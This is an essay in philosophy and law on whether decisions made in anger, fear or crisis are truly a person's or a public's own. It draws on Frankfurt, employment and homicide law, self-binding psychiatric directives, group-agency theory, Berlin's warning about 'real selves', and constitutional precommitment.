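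The case would be different if the manager had pushed the nurse into resigning. Frankfurt also described when one person has another in his power. The victim depends on him for something, needs it to avoid becoming seriously worse off, and is asked for something unfair in return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* remark that these conditions give a very different picture of coercion from the one philosophers usually associate with Frankfurt. They suit questions of authority better because they concern the conduct of both people. Suppose the manager had said that the nurse would never get a reference, which she needed and could get nowhere else, unless she resigned. Her resignation would then be open to challenge even if she had thought it over for a week and signed it calmly.

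### Ignorance and incapacity

A calm person can decide badly because she doesn't know something. Perhaps two new nurses were due to start on the Monday and nobody had told the staff. The nurse would not have learned this by resting, but hearing it might have ended her anger immediately, even if she was exhausted. Ignorance can also excuse a person without making her decision any less binding. In *Omar*, Judge Stout reviewed an earlier case in which an employer wrote to a Ms Willoughby ending her employment because it wrongly expected her to accept self-employed terms. She had not accepted them, and took the letter at face value. The Court of Appeal held that the letter had ended her employment and that the employer could not take it back.

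Incapacity is a more basic failure. Zürcher, Elger and Trachsel (2019), in *The notion of free will and its ethical relevance for decision-making capacity*, list four abilities that doctors commonly look for before they accept a patient's decision: understanding the relevant information, appreciating how it applies to her situation, reasoning about her options, and communicating a choice. Doctors assess these abilities for a particular decision at a particular time. A patient may be capable of choosing lunch but not of deciding about chemotherapy, and her capacity may change from one day to the next.

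Stress can reduce these abilities, since it impairs working memory, but they are often still sufficient. The nurse knew what resigning was and that she would lose her job. If she had been so exhausted that she thought she was talking to her sister, she would have lacked capacity. A patient may weigh up a frightening diagnosis less well than she would a mortgage, but she usually still has enough capacity to consent to treatment. If fear alone removed that capacity, many patients would be unable to consent.

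Zürcher and colleagues want to add free will to this test. Drawing on Frankfurt, they argue that a patient properly appreciates her situation only if she can identify with the desire she acts on. Their example of someone who can't is a billionaire who, during a manic episode, cannot resist buying sailing yachts. It is a good example, but the proposal could also exclude people whose consent doctors ought to accept. A woman may agree to chemotherapy out of a fear of death that she despises, when she wanted to be moved by courage or love of her children. She still understands the treatment perfectly well, and it would be wrong to withhold it until she accepted her motive.

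### How legal and medical rules deal with pressure

Lawmakers have often had to decide what to do about people who act in anger, in haste or during an illness. None of the four rules below depends on the person's second-order volitions.

| Rule | Question it answers | Calm | Delay | Prior commitment | Later endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control in homicide | Responsibility | Not required, though a considered desire for revenge defeats the defence | No | No | No |
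| Cancelling a purchase | Authority | No | Yes | No | No, since silence is enough to keep the purchase |
| Resigning in the heat of the moment | Authority | Relevant only to whether the words seemed meant | Relevant only as evidence | No | Relevant only as evidence |
| Self-binding psychiatric directive | Authority | The patient must have capacity when she signs | No | Yes | No |

Under the Homicide Act 1957, English jurors in provocation cases had to decide whether the provocation was enough to make a reasonable man do as the defendant did (section quoted in *Loss of self-control as a defence*). *Anger and Fear as Justifiable Preludes for Loss of Self-Control* (Edwards, 2010) explains that judges also required a "sudden and temporary" loss of self-control. Parliament replaced this defence in 2009. The present rule, in a section headed *Partial defence to murder*, has three conditions: the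 killing must result from a loss of self-control, the loss must have a "qualifying trigger", and a person of the defendant's sex and age, with normal tolerance and self-restraint and in the same circumstances, might have reacted in the same or a similar way. The loss need not be sudden, but the defence fails if the defendant acted in "a considered desire for revenge".

The *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* also limits the triggers. One is fear of serious violence, which Edwards notes had not been a ground before. The other is something done or said that amounted to extremely grave circumstances and gave the defendant a justifiable sense of being seriously wronged. A successful defence reduces the crime to manslaughter but does not excuse it.

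A killer can use the loss of control defence even if he wholeheartedly embraced his rage. If a person of normal restraint would have held back, he cannot use it, even if he has fought his temper all his life and hated it as he struck. Jurors must also ignore any circumstance that is relevant only because it reduced the defendant's general capacity for self-restraint. Hume would have blamed a person less for an act that came from a hasty temper, but under this rule the temper doesn't help the defendant. In *Loss of Control in the Appeal Courts*, Sullivan, Crombag and Child see advantages in giving courts as much discretion as possible to weigh all the extenuating circumstances, and suggest interpreting the requirement of lost self-control in a way that moves the law closer to this.

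In the United Kingdom, regulations made in 2013 let consumers cancel most purchases of goods bought online, by telephone or from a seller at the door. They have until fourteen days after the goods arrive and need not give a reason. If the seller failed to tell them about this right, they can have up to a year longer. The European directive behind the regulations justifies the right on the grounds that people who buy at a distance cannot inspect the goods before buying, and people who buy on the doorstep may be surprised or under psychological pressure.

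So the same remedy covers ignorance and stress, and nobody has to prove either. Under these regulations, a man who compared vacuum cleaners for a month and ordered one online can send it back, while a man who panicked in a shop and bought the first one he saw has no such right. The rule relies only on delay. It is fair to sellers because they know about it in advance and can allow for returns in their prices. It would be much harder to justify if buyers could claim afterwards that they had not been themselves.

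**Resignations.** Under *Omar*, employees get no cooling-off period of this kind. Judge Stout held in the Employment Appeal Tribunal that there is no "special circumstances" exception for words spoken in the heat of the moment, and that the reasonable-bystander test applies to every resignation. Anger, haste, immaturity, mental impairment or extreme pressure may lead a tribunal to decide that the speaker did not appear to mean what they said, but none of these is enough by itself. Courts have upheld resignations and dismissals by people who were angry, stressed or depressed.

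The Court of Appeal had suggested in Ms Willoughby's case that an employer should allow a "cooling off" period before acting on angry words. This would let the speaker show that he had never really intended to resign, not let him change his mind. Judge Stout thought that even this suggestion came too close to placing a duty on employers to check. The longer an employee waits before retracting, the more likely it is that he has only changed his mind. Tribunals also remain cautious about excusing haste. In *BTU Installation and Maintenance Ltd v Mr J Coggin* (2023), the employer appealed to the Employment Appeal Tribunal partly on the ground that the first tribunal had not properly explained why this was one of the rare cases that called for a cooling-off period.

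Some people with bipolar disorder know from experience that they will refuse treatment once they become manic. A self-binding directive, often called a Ulysses contract, lets them ask in advance to be treated despite that refusal. Dutch law has had detailed rules for these directives since 2020. A patient aged sixteen or over who can reasonably judge her own interests may draw one up with the clinician responsible for her care. It sets out the circumstances in which compulsory treatment should begin to prevent serious harm, what the treatment will be, and how long it may last. A judge must still authorize the treatment.

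A self-binding directive has authority because the patient made a commitment while she had capacity. That authority doesn't depend on her being calm when she signed or grateful afterwards. The difficult case is a patient who is ill enough to trigger the directive but still has the capacity to refuse. In England and Wales, a person who still has capacity can withdraw an advance refusal of treatment at any time, so the later decision prevails there. A defender of self-binding has to explain why the earlier decision should prevail. Calm is a weak explanation, because the women who decided before labour that they preferred to avoid anaesthesia were calm but did not know how bad the pain would be. Experience is a better explanation, because a patient who has lived through five manic episodes and their consequences may know more about the sixth than she will be able to keep in mind during it.

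Judges come closest to the idea of a considered self in cases about a person's decision to die. Zürcher reports that Switzerland's highest court distinguished a wish to die that expresses a treatable mental disorder from a "self-determined, well-considered and lasting decision". Germany's Constitutional Court similarly required the decision to have some permanence and firmness and not to come from an acute mental illness. Zürcher also quotes a brief to the United States Supreme Court by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin and others. They accepted that a state may override an impulsive or depressed choice that does not reflect a person's "enduring convictions", to protect people from mistaken and irrevocable acts.

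It makes sense to insist that a wish to die be lasting, even if lasting desires are no more a person's own than brief ones. A person who waits can still decide to die later, but can't reconsider once dead. Many such wishes also pass with time and treatment. These reasons apply whatever the real self is, and they are much weaker when a decision is easy to reverse.

### When the nurse may have her job back

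The manager can always let the nurse withdraw her resignation without establishing that the decision wasn't hers. If the post is still open and she is good at the job, it is enough that they both want her to return.

It is harder to say when the manager *ought* to let the nurse withdraw her resignation even if the manager would rather not. That depends mostly on what the manager could see that night. The manager knew how long the nurse had been working. If she had never spoken like this before, and on her way out she reminded a colleague to save her a seat at Thursday's training, a reasonable bystander might well have doubted that she meant to resign. Under *Omar*, her words would then never have counted as a resignation. Her phone call at seven would be good evidence that she hadn't meant to resign because it came so soon, whereas the same call three weeks later would be very weak evidence.

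Suppose an employee resigns in anger, pulling off her badge. If a tribunal judges the resignation by how it looked to her manager, her second-order volition (which desire she wants to act on) matters only if it showed. If she cried out "I don't want to do this" as she pulled off the badge, the manager had a reason to wait before accepting the resignation. If she only thought those words, the manager could not have known, though she has a better claim that the act did not express her than if she had endorsed her anger, and perhaps a better excuse. She may also have fully endorsed her anger but looked as if she did not mean to resign. A tribunal could then find that she had never resigned, although on Frankfurt's account she had resigned of her own free will.

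The nurse could also use an argument that Collins makes on the UK Labour Law Blog. He distinguishes giving notice, which ends the contract by itself, from walking out without notice, which is a breach and ends the contract only when the employer accepts the breach. The nurse said she was resigning immediately, so on Collins's analysis her contract was still in force if the manager had not accepted this by seven, even if she meant what she said. This is open to dispute, because Judge Stout said an earlier judgment was wrong to treat a resignation as a breach of this kind.

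The hospital's own conduct also matters. Its managers left the ward short of staff and kept the nurse there for a double shift. That was not a threat, but it would be unfair for them to take advantage of a state they had helped produce, especially if they had been hoping she would leave. Judge Stout had this kind of opportunism in mind when she refused to treat an employer's own understanding of the words as decisive.

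An earlier agreement would be an even stronger reason to ask again. Suppose the nurse had told the manager in the spring, "If I ever quit at the end of a double shift, ask me again the next day", and the manager had agreed. The manager should then ask. But if the nurse still wants to leave after she has slept, her earlier request is no reason to keep her, because she asked only to be asked again.

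Several other facts are much weaker reasons to set her resignation aside. She was under stress, but so are many people who resign and mean it. She is calm now, but that shows only that she has slept. She would have stayed if someone had brought her a chair, but the colleague might also have stayed if her own parents had moved nearer. The resignation may have been foolish, but it can still take effect. Regret does not decide the matter either, because people also regret decisions they made slowly and calmly.

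By the time a nurse who resigned under stress asks for her job back, other people may have relied on what she said. Suppose her manager reasonably believed her and by noon had promised the post to an agency nurse, who turned down other work to take it. Undoing the resignation would then harm the agency nurse, who had done nothing wrong. The nurse who resigned would therefore have a weaker claim to the post, even if she had been horrified by her own shouting. If the manager has only crossed her name off the rota, letting her return would cause almost no trouble, and she could reasonably ask for it while admitting that she had meant what she said.

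## Whether a group can have a considered will

The assembly that repeals its detention law can admit, like the nurse asking for her job back, that it meant to do what it did. Some members go further and tell reporters that the country was not itself that week. If they mean this as Frankfurt might, they are claiming that the country was moved by fear but wanted to be moved by something else. A nurse could have such a desire, but it is much less clear what in a country could have one.

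Perhaps individual citizens each have wants about their own preferences, and sometimes pass laws to help themselves live up to those wants. This idea requires nothing in a country except its people. A bolder idea is that the assembly, or the whole state, is an agent in its own right and can review its own aims.

### Preferences about preferences in politics

The economist Amartya Sen came to the modest idea by criticizing economic theory. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he wrote that economists give a person a single preference ordering and expect it to describe what she chooses, what is good for her and what she thinks ought to happen. Anyone with no use for these distinctions, he wrote, "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in the online post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

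Sen proposed meta-rankings, which rank the different ways of ordering the actions open to someone. Suppose that M is the most moral ordering of a woman's possible actions and C is the ordering that her actual choices reveal. Ordering A ranks the actions by her own welfare, including the pleasure and pain she feels on other people's behalf, and B ranks them by her interests with that sympathy left out. She might rank the four, from best to worst, as M, C, A, B. She would then think that M is best and that her actual conduct, though it falls short of M, is better than simply pursuing her own welfare.

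A meta-ranking can be incomplete, and it need not concern morality. Sen thought it could express political priorities, or a wish to like vegetarian food more or smoking less. It differs from a second-order volition because someone may rank a saint's preferences above her own without wanting to be moved by them.

Albert Hirschman, another economist, drew on both Frankfurt and Sen in *Against Parsimony* (1984) to distinguish two ways people's preferences change. Someone's taste may drift from apples to pears without any thought, but she may also argue herself out of a preference she has come to dislike. Hirschman thought economists overlooked this second kind of change when they advised governments. They tended to recommend charging a factory for its pollution, which makes polluting more expensive but doesn't change the owner's values. Legislators who forbid pollution often also hope to stigmatize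 it, so that people stop wanting to pollute.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied the idea to democracy in *Preferences and Politics* (1991). Someone who watches situation comedies every evening may vote for public funding of serious broadcasting. Sunstein did not consider this hypocritical, because people have wishes about their wishes and may use the law to act on them.

He also listed three kinds of case in which a government may override people's preferences as consumers, and *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?* discusses this list critically. Laws may express collective judgments, such as a hope for social justice. They may override preferences that people have adapted to unjust conditions. They may also help people with choices, such as taking up smoking, that harm them over a lifetime. Second-order preferences don't support all three equally. A woman who has accepted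 a life of few opportunities may have no wish to want more. Her second-order preferences then give no reason to override her preference, though there may be other good reasons to do so.

Votes are also imperfect evidence of which desires people want to be moved by. Sen observed that a single vote hardly ever changes the result of a large election, and suggested that many people vote simply to record what they truly prefer. This fits Sunstein's picture of the viewer. But it also means that a smoker can vote for a cigarette tax with little chance that her vote will make her pay it. She may want her desire to quit to prevail, or she may only like to think of herself as someone who wants that.

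The larger limit on the modest idea is that laws apply to everybody. Suppose a hundred smokers vote on whether to close the only tobacconist in their town. Seventy wish they could stop smoking and vote to close it. The other thirty enjoy smoking, have no regrets and vote against. By closing the shop, the seventy help themselves have the will they want, but they also restrict the thirty. The majority may have excellent reasons for this, such as the cost of treating lung cancer. But because a second-order volition is about one's own will, they can't justify the closure to the thirty as something the thirty really want.

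On this reading, "the country was not itself" could mean that most citizens who supported the detention law wished, even as they supported it, that fear were not their motive. This claim is intelligible, and a pollster could have looked for evidence of it at the time. Some of these citizens, but not all, would have had that wish.

### Three members and two majorities

Christian List and Philip Pettit have defended the idea that some groups are agents over and above their members. List's *Do group agents have free will?* (2023) defines a group agent as a collective whose organization makes it function as a goal-directed agent in its own right. Strikers acting together or two people carrying a sofa are not necessarily group agents, but companies, courts and states can be. Pettit's *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* groups states with clubs and churches.

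List and Pettit argue that what a group wants can't always be what most of its members want, and a small example shows why. Suppose the assembly has only three members, Anna, Ben and Carla. All three agree that the police should detain suspects without charge if and only if there is an emergency and an emergency justifies such detention. Anna thinks both conditions are met. Ben thinks there is an emergency but that nothing justifies detention without charge. Carla thinks an emergency would justify it, but she doesn't think one bomb amounts to an emergency.

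| | There is an emergency | An emergency justifies detention | Detain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgments are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. If the speaker of the assembly asks only whether to detain, the bill fails by two votes to one. If the speaker instead takes a vote on each condition and derives the decision from the results, the bill passes. List calls this second method the premise-based procedure.

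This result does not depend on fear. Ben and Carla could hold their views calmly, after a month of hearings, and keep them for years. So even if everyone is calm and well informed, there may be no answer to what the assembly wants on reflection until somebody chooses a procedure.

Both procedures have drawbacks. A vote on the bill alone follows most members' wishes about what to do, but leaves the assembly unable to explain its decision. It can't say that there was no emergency, or that an emergency would not have justified detention, because a majority rejects each explanation. The premise-based procedure supplies reasons, but it passes a law that most members oppose. It also gives Ben a motive to misreport his opinion. If he votes against his own belief and says there is no emergency, that condition fails and so does the bill.

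A group can even reach a decision that all its members oppose. In List's example, a company will install a safety device only if three conditions hold. A majority of the board accepts each condition, but every member rejects one of them and therefore opposes the device. The same could happen in the assembly if the members added a third condition, that the police know whom to detain, and only Anna doubted it. The premise-based procedure would then produce a detention law that no member wanted.

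If an assembly votes on which procedure to use, it needs a procedure for that vote too, and this restarts the regress that Watson found in Frankfurt's hierarchy. In practice, most assemblies stop at standing orders adopted long before the dispute. These can have authority because members accepted them without knowing whom they would favour. That gives the losing side a reason to accept the result as fair, but not a reason to think that it expresses what the assembly is like deep down.

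### Whether a group can review its own aims

A group could be an agent and still be a wanton. List argues that group agents can have free will if they have intentions, can do otherwise and control their actions through those intentions. A firm that pursues profit shrewdly might meet all three conditions yet have no way to ask whether profit should motivate it.

Hess (2014), in *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)*, comes closer to what Frankfurt had in mind. She argues that corporations act freely when they act on their own commitments and respond to reasons. Her imaginary company, ACME, might discover that its new practices harm the environment, and then reject, modify or affirm them. Its managers might do this deliberately, or people in different departments might each respond to the costs that reach them until the company's habits change without anyone planning it. If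 one employee notices the damage and does nothing, Hess says the employee has discovered it but ACME has not.

Reviewing a practice is still different from wanting a particular motive to prevail. A better counterpart to a second-order volition is a rule that forbids members of an assembly to vote on matters in which they have money at stake. The rule concerns which considerations should move the assembly, whatever it decides. If members with shares in a security firm broke the rule and carried the detention bill, the others could fairly say that the assembly had acted on a motive it had rejected. Such a rule resembles Bratman's standing policies more than Frankfurt's volitions, which may last only a moment.

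Members would find it much harder to write a similar rule against fear, because the people enforcing it would probably be frightened too. List also accepts that group agents arguably lack conscious experience. If so, an assembly cannot itself feel panic or calm, and only its members could have panicked that week.

Hess holds that a belief forced on a corporation in violation of its existing commitments is not really the corporation's, and compares this to brainwashing. If the assembly had refused for a century to let anyone be held without charge, a member who regrets the detention law might likewise say that the law is not really the assembly's. But the comparison fits a foreign army's decree better than a vote by the assembly's own members under its own rules, which can be a change of mind even when it breaks with a long tradition.

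Even if the assembly is an agent, "the country" may not be. Hess leaves open whether citizens are members of the collective that governs them. On her account, this depends on how far their actions shape, and are shaped by, its commitments. A civil servant who drafts regulations plainly qualifies, while someone who votes once every four years may not. So the assembly might have a considered view of the detention law without the public having one.

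### Waldron's disanalogy

Lawyers and political theorists often compare a constitution to the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to the comparison because a public is many people rather than one Ulysses.

A woman might hand a friend her car keys before a party because she thinks driving drunk is wrong. If she demands them back at midnight, the friend can refuse on the basis of the woman's own judgment, which she will hold again in the morning. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Waldron argued that citizens who differ over rights are in a different position. After equally careful thought, some have concluded that detention without charge is always wrong, and others that it is sometimes right. If one side writes its view into the constitution, the result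 is what Waldron called "the artificially sustained ascendancy of one view", rather than a people protecting its better judgment from a lapse.

His objection applies directly to the assembly. The members who opposed the law from the beginning were entirely themselves that week, and as far as anyone knows, so were those who still think it was a good law. The assembly has no earlier state that all its members would agree to return to.

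The philosopher Thomas Szanto makes a related point about irrationality in *Collaborative Irrationality, Akrasia, and Groupthink* (2017). A person who acts against her own judgment is in conflict with herself. But if one person makes the judgment and another acts against it, Szanto notes that we would normally call it an ordinary social conflict. He thinks a group can be irrational only if it has something like a unified point of view, a set of reasons by which it assesses what it believes and does.

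Some groups betray an aim that all their members share. Szanto discusses a therapy group for smokers, a kind of case that the psychologist Irving Janis had made famous. In Janis's account, everyone had joined to stop smoking, but the members soon agreed that heavy smoking was almost incurable. They turned on a man who had managed to quit, and applauded when he announced at the next meeting that he was back to two packs a day. An observer could say that this group had betrayed its members' shared aim, and could do so without taking sides between them. A public that disagrees about detention without charge usually has no such aim. Everyone may want to be safe and free, but people disagree about how much of one to give up for the other.

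### The person as a team

A defender of the comparison can answer that Waldron overstates how unified individuals are. Gold, in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control*, describes a person over time as a team of momentary agents. Her model comes from experiments in which players may put money into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among them. The multiplier is greater than 1 but less than the number of players, so each £1 a player puts in increases the group's total but returns less than £1 to her. With four players and a pot that doubles, she gets back 50p, while the group as a whole gains £1. Each player does best by keeping her money, but all four do better if everyone pays in than if no one does.

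Gold argues that giving up smoking can have the same structure. Today's smoker bears the whole burden of going without a cigarette, while much of the benefit goes to the same woman decades later. If she asks only what is best for her now, she smokes, and she does the same tomorrow. She can avoid this by asking what she should do as a person who exists over time, and then doing today's share of it. Sunstein drew the same comparison when he called such cases *intrapersonal collective action problems*. Gold concedes that the comparison isn't exact, because a person's momentary agents act in turn and the later ones may know what the earlier ones did.

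This reply narrows the gap, but it does not help those who want to find a real self in the public. If the nurse at night and the nurse in the morning are like two members of an assembly, the morning nurse has no more right to speak for both than Carla has to speak for Ben. The comparison therefore weakens the case for trusting one person's considered self, without adding any reason to look for such a self in a group.

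Waldron himself described a person who resembles a divided public. Bridget, who is torn about religion, commits herself to believing in God, locks away the books that might make her doubt, and gives a friend the key. Months later, her doubts return and she asks for the key back. Waldron thought that a friend who refused would be taking sides in an argument that Bridget is still having with herself. Her case is quite unlike the drunk driver's, though both women planned ahead and changed their minds.

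The reply leaves one difference between persons and publics in place. When a majority overrules Ben, he still holds the defeated view and has to obey anyway, but nobody is left in that position when the nurse overrules her earlier self. Sacrifices also look quite different when the benefit goes to someone else. The smoker who goes without today may keep her own health, but a man whom the police hold for four months without charge gains nothing if his neighbours sleep better.

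### Bosanquet's real will

In *The Philosophical Theory of the State* (1899), the British philosopher Bernard Bosanquet moved in a few sentences from something close to the considered self to a collective will. No single act shows everything that a person wants, he argued, so what she wants at one moment needs correcting by what she wants at all the others. He added that she can't complete the correction without harmonizing her wants with other people's. After enough of this, he admitted, her will would return to her "in a shape in which we should not know it again". He called this her real will, as opposed to her actual will at any given moment, and thought that the institutions of the state largely embodied it.

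The weak step in Bosanquet's argument is the move from what one person wants at other times to what other people want. A woman who wants a quiet house has to take account of a neighbour who plays the drums, and if they agree that he will stop at nine, she has good reason to accept the arrangement. It doesn't follow that she really wanted drumming until nine. Bosanquet thought the state should use force mainly to remove obstacles to a good life, so he did not favour an all-powerful state. But his theory made it difficult for a citizen to say that the state was acting against her will.

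The sociologist L. T. Hobhouse attacked Bosanquet's theory in *The Metaphysical Theory of the State* (1918). He blamed the German bombing of London partly on the doctrine of Hegel, whom Bosanquet followed in part. That charge is far-fetched, but his criticism of Bosanquet does not depend on it. Hobhouse divided the theory into three claims: that people are free when they follow their real will, that their real will is the general will, and that the state embodies the general will.

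He denied each of them. What a person would want if she were fully rational may be better than what she wants now, but it is not more real. Two people who want the same thing have similar wills, but they do not share a single will. And existing institutions are largely the result of struggle and compromise, so they can exist without anyone having willed them as a whole. The assembly that passes a law opposed by every member is an extreme example of this. Hobhouse's complaint about the word "real" also applies to the nurse's sister, if she thinks that staying would have been better and therefore says that the nurse really wanted to stay.

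### Berlin's warning

Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known version of this criticism in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He distinguished negative freedom, the absence of interference by others, from positive freedom, being one's own master. Someone who wants to master herself must think of one part of herself as ruling another. Berlin observed that philosophers had identified the ruling part with reason, a higher nature, and the self that calculates what will satisfy it in the long run. They then enlarged it into a group, such as a church, a nation or a state, that could impose its will on its members in the name of their "true" selves.

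Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good is sometimes justifiable. He was alarmed by the further claim that they are not being coerced at all, because their real selves have consented. A minister might tell the man in the police cell that the detention law protects him too. That could be true, and the man could argue about it. But if the minister says that the man, as a true member of the nation, has chosen his own detention, the man's protests no longer count as evidence of what he wants. Berlin called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses. He acknowledged that people could abuse the idea of negative freedom in a similar way, but thought the picture of a divided self had lent itself to this more easily.

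### What a defender of Frankfurt can answer

Like the theories Berlin warned about, the 1971 version of Frankfurt's account divides the person, but it lacks the features that made Bosanquet's argument possible. A second-order volition is a desire the person actually has when she acts, even if she formed it capriciously, and not one she would have if she were wiser or had corrected her wants against everyone else's. Because the desire concerns her own will, a state cannot have it on her behalf. Watson's theory is a little more exposed to Berlin's criticism because it relies on what a person would say in a cool moment, but the values must still be hers.

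A defender can add that Frankfurt was explaining what makes a desire a person's own, and that this doesn't settle who may use force on that person. Suppose somebody locks the unwilling addict in a room until his craving passes. The addict may be grateful, and his jailer may have helped him get the will he wants. But if he was shouting to be let out, his jailer still coerced him, and Frankfurt's account doesn't require anyone to deny that.

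These answers are good, but they leave two gaps. Frankfurt allowed that people can be mistaken about their own second-order desires, so an official could claim to know better than a citizen which of her desires she wants to act on. The experiments on the true self suggest that the official would tend to pick the desires he himself approved of. A defender has to insist on evidence about this particular citizen, and her own account will usually be the best evidence available.

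The other problem, manipulation, is harder to solve. Berlin pointed out that if freedom is simply the ability to do what one wishes, a tyrant who conditions his subjects to want the life he has designed for them has set them free. The tyrant could condition their second-order volitions too, as Watson's example of *Brave New World* suggests, and Frankfurt's reply on manipulation commits him to accepting that such subjects may act of their own free will. Frankfurt could still condemn the tyrant for what he did to them, but he could not object that their obedience was not their own.

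## Judging what a public decides in a crisis

Even if a public has no real self, its members can foresee that they may decide badly when they are frightened, and they can make rules for that in advance. James Madison, in *The Federalist 63* (1788), made the classic argument for doing so. He was defending the proposed United States Senate, whose members would serve for six years and whom state legislatures, not voters, would choose. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed the essay, but scholars generally attribute it to Madison.)

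Madison thought that the "cool and deliberate sense of the community" should prevail over its rulers in the end, but that the people sometimes call for measures they will later be "the most ready to lament and condemn". A steady body of senators could delay such measures until people had recovered their judgment. He believed that a senate might have saved the Athenians from sentencing citizens to drink hemlock one day and voting them statues the next.

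Besides fear and anger, Madison worried about people being tempted by an unfair advantage or misled by "interested men". Someone can be calm and still be misled for a long time. Madison expected a large country to be less prone to sudden passions than a crowded city, but he thought that once a falsehood had spread across it, people might believe it for longer.

Madison's senators would also have had to predict which measures the people would regret. A senator who dislikes a bill will easily believe that the people will come to dislike it too. As a partial remedy, Madison suggested asking how a measure would look to impartial people in other countries. People are usually calmer about a bombing in another country, but some of their calm comes from being in no danger, as Hume's remarks on distance would suggest.

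### A sober people and a drunk one

The political theorist Stephen Holmes (1988) found one version of this idea in Friedrich Hayek. Holmes's *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* sums it up by comparing a constitution to Peter when sober and the electorate to Peter when drunk. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* quotes an earlier comparison from Spinoza, who pointed out that the Persians worshipped their kings as gods but did not let them repeal established laws.

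János Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, sets out what the comparison with Ulysses requires. Ulysses identifies with his present decision and disowns the later one in advance. Because he tells the crew exactly what to do, they carry out his will rather than their own. On this model, the founders of a state write down its basic principles while calm and authorize judges to strike down any law that violates them.

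Judges have a harder job than Ulysses's crew. The crew only had to keep him tied up until the ship passed the sirens' island, but judges need a good deal of interpretation to decide whether four months in a cell without charge violates a promise of "liberty." Ulysses also had a reliable warning about the sirens, which Pelc recalls came from the goddess Circe. A public has to rely on its memory of earlier panics, and its members may disagree about which events were panics.

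Elster came to think that he had taken the comparison too seriously in his earlier work. The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip helped change his mind by remarking that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. The same is often true of emergency laws. After the attacks of September 2001, the British Parliament let the government indefinitely detain foreign terrorist suspects it could not deport. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against this law in 2004. A post on Leiter Reports (2004) attacked the ruling and complained of civil libertarians who dogmatically refuse to trade liberty for security. But British citizens who supported this trade gave up none of their own liberty, because the law applied only to foreigners.

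Rothwell (2025) denies that a real commitment has to be self-imposed. If that is right, a constitution could commit people who never agreed to it, and its authority over them would have to come from something other than their own sober decision.

Holmes argued that a large group has good reason to make its decision procedure hard to change, even if all its members are always rational, because they cannot decide anything together until they have settled how to decide. Jeremy Waldron, who doubts that a divided public resembles Ulysses, replied that settling a procedure is not self-binding, because it rules out no particular decision. Kis reports that Waldron also thought that if the worry is about short bouts of hysteria, some delaying procedure would deal with them without giving judges the last word.

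### Constitutions written in a crisis

The people who write constitutions are rarely calm themselves. Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, found that new constitutions in Europe and North America since the 1780s have almost always followed a crisis, such as a revolution, a defeat in war or the collapse of a regime. The clearest exception is Sweden's constitution of 1974, which took almost two decades to prepare.

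In the summer of 1789, the French king massed troops near Versailles, where the assembly was sitting, and the assembly relied on the crowds in Paris as a counterweight. Radical delegates insisted on roll-call votes, which let them circulate their opponents' names in the city. Elster reports that the resulting fear had much to do with the defeat of a proposal for two chambers, the kind of institution Madison had recommended as a protection against passion. The Philadelphia convention of 1787 was not entirely calm either, as Gouverneur Morris told the small states that if persuasion did not unite the country, the sword would.

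Waiting for a quiet period may not help, because people who feel no urgency often fail to agree on a constitution. Elster gives Canada after 1982 and Poland after 1992 as examples.

A defender of self-binding can reply that people may be frightened of one thing and clear-headed about another. For example, delegates surrounded by a king's soldiers may be unusually alert to the danger of arbitrary arrest. This is plausible, but by the same reasoning, an assembly that has just seen a bombing may be unusually alert to the danger of bombs.

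A more promising argument gives up the claim that the founders were sober. Kis argues that one procedure can be more likely than another to allow correct decisions even if nobody involved is irrational. A rule that a judge must review every arrest may be good even if a terrified delegate proposed it, and people may have kept it for two centuries because it works. But this defense of the rule doesn't rely on the founders' state of mind, which makes it awkward to dismiss a later assembly's law merely because of its members' state of mind.

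### Ackerman's mobilized public

Bruce Ackerman, an American constitutional theorist, ranks excited times above quiet ones, the reverse of the usual order. In *We the People*, whose first volume appeared in 1991, he distinguished normal politics, in which most citizens pay little attention and leave decisions to officials, from rare periods in which a great many citizens argue about fundamental questions and eventually decide them. He thought that Americans had done this at the founding, after the Civil War and during the New Deal of the 1930s, and that their decisions in those periods have more authority than ordinary legislation.

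Ackerman's view points to a weakness in Madison's phrase "cool and deliberate". People may be cool about politics because they aren't deliberating about it. In an uneventful year, a voter may hold a mild, unexamined opinion on police powers, then think hard about the subject for the first time after an attack. During the Civil War, Congress proposed the constitutional amendment abolishing slavery, and hardly anyone would now reject it because people felt strongly at the time.

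The best reply is that Ackerman's periods last for years. A movement has to get its proposal onto the agenda, face organized opposition, and keep winning support at elections. An assembly that votes two nights after a bomb has met none of these conditions, however strongly its members and their voters feel. So his theory gives no special authority to whatever people demand in the first week. But it shows that strong feeling alone is a poor reason to discount a public decision, since people felt strongly in all the periods he most admired.

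### Whether frightened governments panic

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule questioned the factual assumption behind this argument, denying that critics had shown governments to be especially prone to panic in emergencies. Fear can focus officials' attention on a threat they had neglected. The officials making emergency policy are often experienced, and may be much calmer than the public. A measure that looks excessive ten years later may have been sensible given what anyone knew at the time. Judges who review it may be just as frightened as the government and know less about the danger. People can also panic about losing their liberties. Posner and Vermeule concluded that governments trade liberty for security about as competently in emergencies as at other times, and that courts should mostly defer to them.

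The effects in the stress experiments were small, which gives this view some support. But the subjects were students making small decisions alone, and a cabinet expecting a second bomb is in a very different position.

Holmes (*In Case of Emergency*, 2009) answers defenders of executive discretion with a scene from a hospital. His daughter was in a coma after a fall, and two nurses rushed in to prepare a transfusion. One read the blood type aloud from the bag and the other read it from the chart. Then they swapped and did it again. They knew that delay was dangerous, but they also knew how easily people in a hurry make fatal mistakes. Among the mistakes common under pressure, Holmes lists freezing, fixing on one danger and missing another, and refusing to admit that a plan has failed.

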